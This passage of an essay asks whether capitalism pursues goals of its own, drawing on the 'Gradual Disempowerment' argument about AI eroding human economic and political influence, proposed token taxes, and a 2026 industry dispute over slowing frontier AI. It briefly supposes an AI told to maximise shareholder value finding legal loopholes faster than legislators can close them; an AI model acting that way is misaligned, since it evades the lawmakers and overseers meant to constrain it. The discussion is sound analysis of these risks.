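The tax changes what the owners do without changing what they want, so if the island repeals it, output goes back to 90 tonnes. An owner who had come to care about the fishing grounds might keep her output down anyway, and might campaign to save the tax. Retraining an AI system until it had a different goal would be like changing what an owner wants, whereas fining it would only make its old goal harder to reach. The tax does not by itself refute Leggett, who could say that capital still seeks its return and has merely adjusted to the new price. But the owners' wish for profit already explains the adjustment.

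Taxes work only if someone passes and enforces them, and here Leggett has a point. The official chiefly responsible for approving OxyContin at the US Food and Drug Administration later went to work for Purdue. A commenter on *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* had another worry, that politicians who have a tool such as a tariff tend to use it well beyond the cases that justify it.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Markets and Artificial Intelligence* describes a hypothetical company that tells a powerful AI to maximise shareholder value as aggressively as it can within the law. The AI might then find loopholes faster than legislators could close them. In that case the AI, rather than capitalism, really would have shareholder value as its goal, and a person would have given it that goal. The essay adds that legislators could still change directors' duties before this happened.

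### If the economy no longer needs people

People can also refuse to cooperate. Workers strike, customers boycott companies, and a firm that nobody will work for has to close. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could remove much of this protection without a sudden takeover. They think today's economies, states and cultures are fairly well "aligned", in the sense of satisfying what humans want, because people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to do the work and the thinking. That dependence gives employers and governments a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

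In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply coffee mostly out of self-interest, and customers can buy it because they earn money by doing useful work. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI does their work more cheaply, that money goes elsewhere, along with the influence that comes from spending it. Firms that insist on close human oversight may lose business to firms that let AI systems decide.

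People could lose influence in this way while getting richer. Suppose they direct all €100 billion of an economy's spending. If output later triples and AI systems direct half the spending, people have €150 billion to spend but only half the say in what gets made. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people struggle to afford food and heating.

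Governments might not help. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to one funded by oil, because neither relies as much on its citizens' taxes and support. If the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on the state as it stops depending on them. Companies made rich by AI could also use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Very little of this argument depends on the system having a goal. The drift can come simply from "individuals and institutions following their local incentives", and an economy can be badly aligned in Kulveit and colleagues' sense without aiming at anything. Some of their language does suggest goals, as when they write of markets that optimise for AI-driven activities, and of people as subjects of economic forces "optimized for purposes beyond their understanding". Those purposes could belong to particular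 AI systems, or the phrase could be a loose way of saying that spending follows whoever has the money. Kulveit and colleagues also imagine states that seek only to preserve their own power, but a state, unlike a market, has institutions that can adopt an aim.

The argument depends on competition being strong enough to overcome resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict and organised opposition. People react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done, just as a rumour about a bank can start a run on it. Their reactions could slow or reverse the process. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and give reasons why they might fail, though they do not show that failure is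 likely.

The change might also be sudden. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model, finds that employers can replace people gradually where people and machines work in the same firms. But if some firms already use only people and others only machines, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human-only firms. For example, if human-only firms make a product for €10, they can survive when machine-only firms cut their cost from €12 to €10.50, but a further cut to €9.50 could put all the human-only firms out of business at once.

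*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will first compete against teams of people and AI assistants. These teams could win business even if their output did not reflect the values of the people in them. Important work would then drift away from what people value while people were still doing it.

Two papers from March 2026 look for a political remedy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the tokens, or small pieces of text, that AI models process, and urges governments to act before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The revenue would not remove Kulveit and colleagues' worry about people who depend on the state, so voters would also need a lasting way to control how governments spend it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defends a special kind of corporation for AI agents against the charge that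 such corporations would speed up disempowerment, arguing that the gains from automation will flow somewhere in any case. Both papers assume that legislators can still change where the money goes, which would be unlikely if the economy had a goal of its own and could reliably get around them.

### A race that its leaders say they would slow

A dispute over the pace of AI development in 2026 offers a test, because several people leading that development said they wanted it to slow down. In July, senior employees of leading AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" and proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, agree on limits with government support, and seek similar limits abroad. Within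 nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown.

Six days later, four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs did not object to a company slowing down by itself, Huamani explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver from competition law so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said the companies did not need to wait for one. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google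 violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. At the end of November, the heads of several laboratories asked for limits again. VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that by then there were still no new laws or real enforcement, and that the models were growing more powerful by the day.

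A coordination failure would look the same as capitalism pursuing a goal of growth over the objections of the people in charge. Suppose two laboratories each value a joint slowdown at 8 and a race at 4. If only one slows down, it gets 1 and the other gets 10. Each does better to race whatever the other does, so both end up with 4, although both would prefer 8. A promise to slow down would not be enough, because each would gain by breaking it.

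If racing against a slower rival is worth only 6, perhaps because the leader also fears an accident, each laboratory would rather slow down as long as the other does. It then needs assurance more than punishment, and outside evaluators might provide that assurance. Amodei's proposals moved from assurance towards punishment. In September he stressed evaluators and coordination. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was outlining legislation, and VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance.

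Competition law helps keep the race going. It exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and the subscribers argued that an agreement to progress more slowly did that. If the pressure comes partly from a rule that Congress could amend, it resembles the result of a policy more than the will of a system. Companies can also resist the pressure. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks without waiting for its competitors.

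Competition can also push in more than one direction. Amodei says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says this made rivals more interested in those practices, and he compares the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand. If he is right, the race's direction depends partly on what engineers and customers care about.

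Some critics doubt that the companies wanted to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to business. Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Karpf says Amodei's proposals would make competitors adopt practices Anthropic already had, and that evaluators without government power would be too weak to restrain Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made a similar charge about the November plan, which he said would impose fixed costs that only big laboratories could afford. An audit that costs $10 million a year is a minor expense for a company with $10 billion of revenue, but takes half the revenue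 of one with $20 million.

Self-interest explains why the leading company might want everyone to slow down, but it is a weaker explanation for the support of three companies that, by Karpf's account, were behind Anthropic. All four might still gain at the expense of smaller firms. A better test of sincerity would be whether a company backs a rule that restricts it more than its rivals, such as a limit that applies only to the most capable models. Even if every endorsement was insincere, the companies would have kept racing because they wanted to, which would not be evidence that the system has a goal.

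### Who is responsible, and what to expect next

Members of a group are responsible for what they do on its behalf, even when the group really is an agent, as a soldier is in an army. So even if capitalism had goals, an executive who said that the market demanded higher sales of OxyContin would still be responsible for their own actions. Purdue and some of its executives pleaded guilty to crimes, and the company and its owners, the Sackler family, later agreed to pay around $7 billion. Such a settlement is possible because a court can identify who did what and who has the money to pay, whereas a market has no money of its own and nobody to answer for it.

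A coordination failure spreads responsibility differently. A laboratory that would lose its business by slowing down alone has some excuse for continuing, but that excuse doesn't cover lobbying against a limit that would also bind its rivals. Much of the responsibility then falls on the legislators and officials who could impose the limit.

Believing that capitalism has a goal also affects what people try. An activist who thinks capital will defeat every restriction may give up on legislation, while one who blames incentives will look for incentives to change. Eleven weeks without a new law is weak evidence that no law can pass, since legislation often takes years.

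The rule of thumb that "capital seeks a return" is often useful. An observer using it would have expected Purdue to find willing distributors. It is much less helpful about the slowdown, which could raise returns by limiting competition or lower them by delaying new products. It also doesn't explain why Altman and Zuckerberg disagreed. Someone trying to get a pacing law through Congress would learn more by asking what each company stood to lose under it and whether its rivals would have to obey the same limits.
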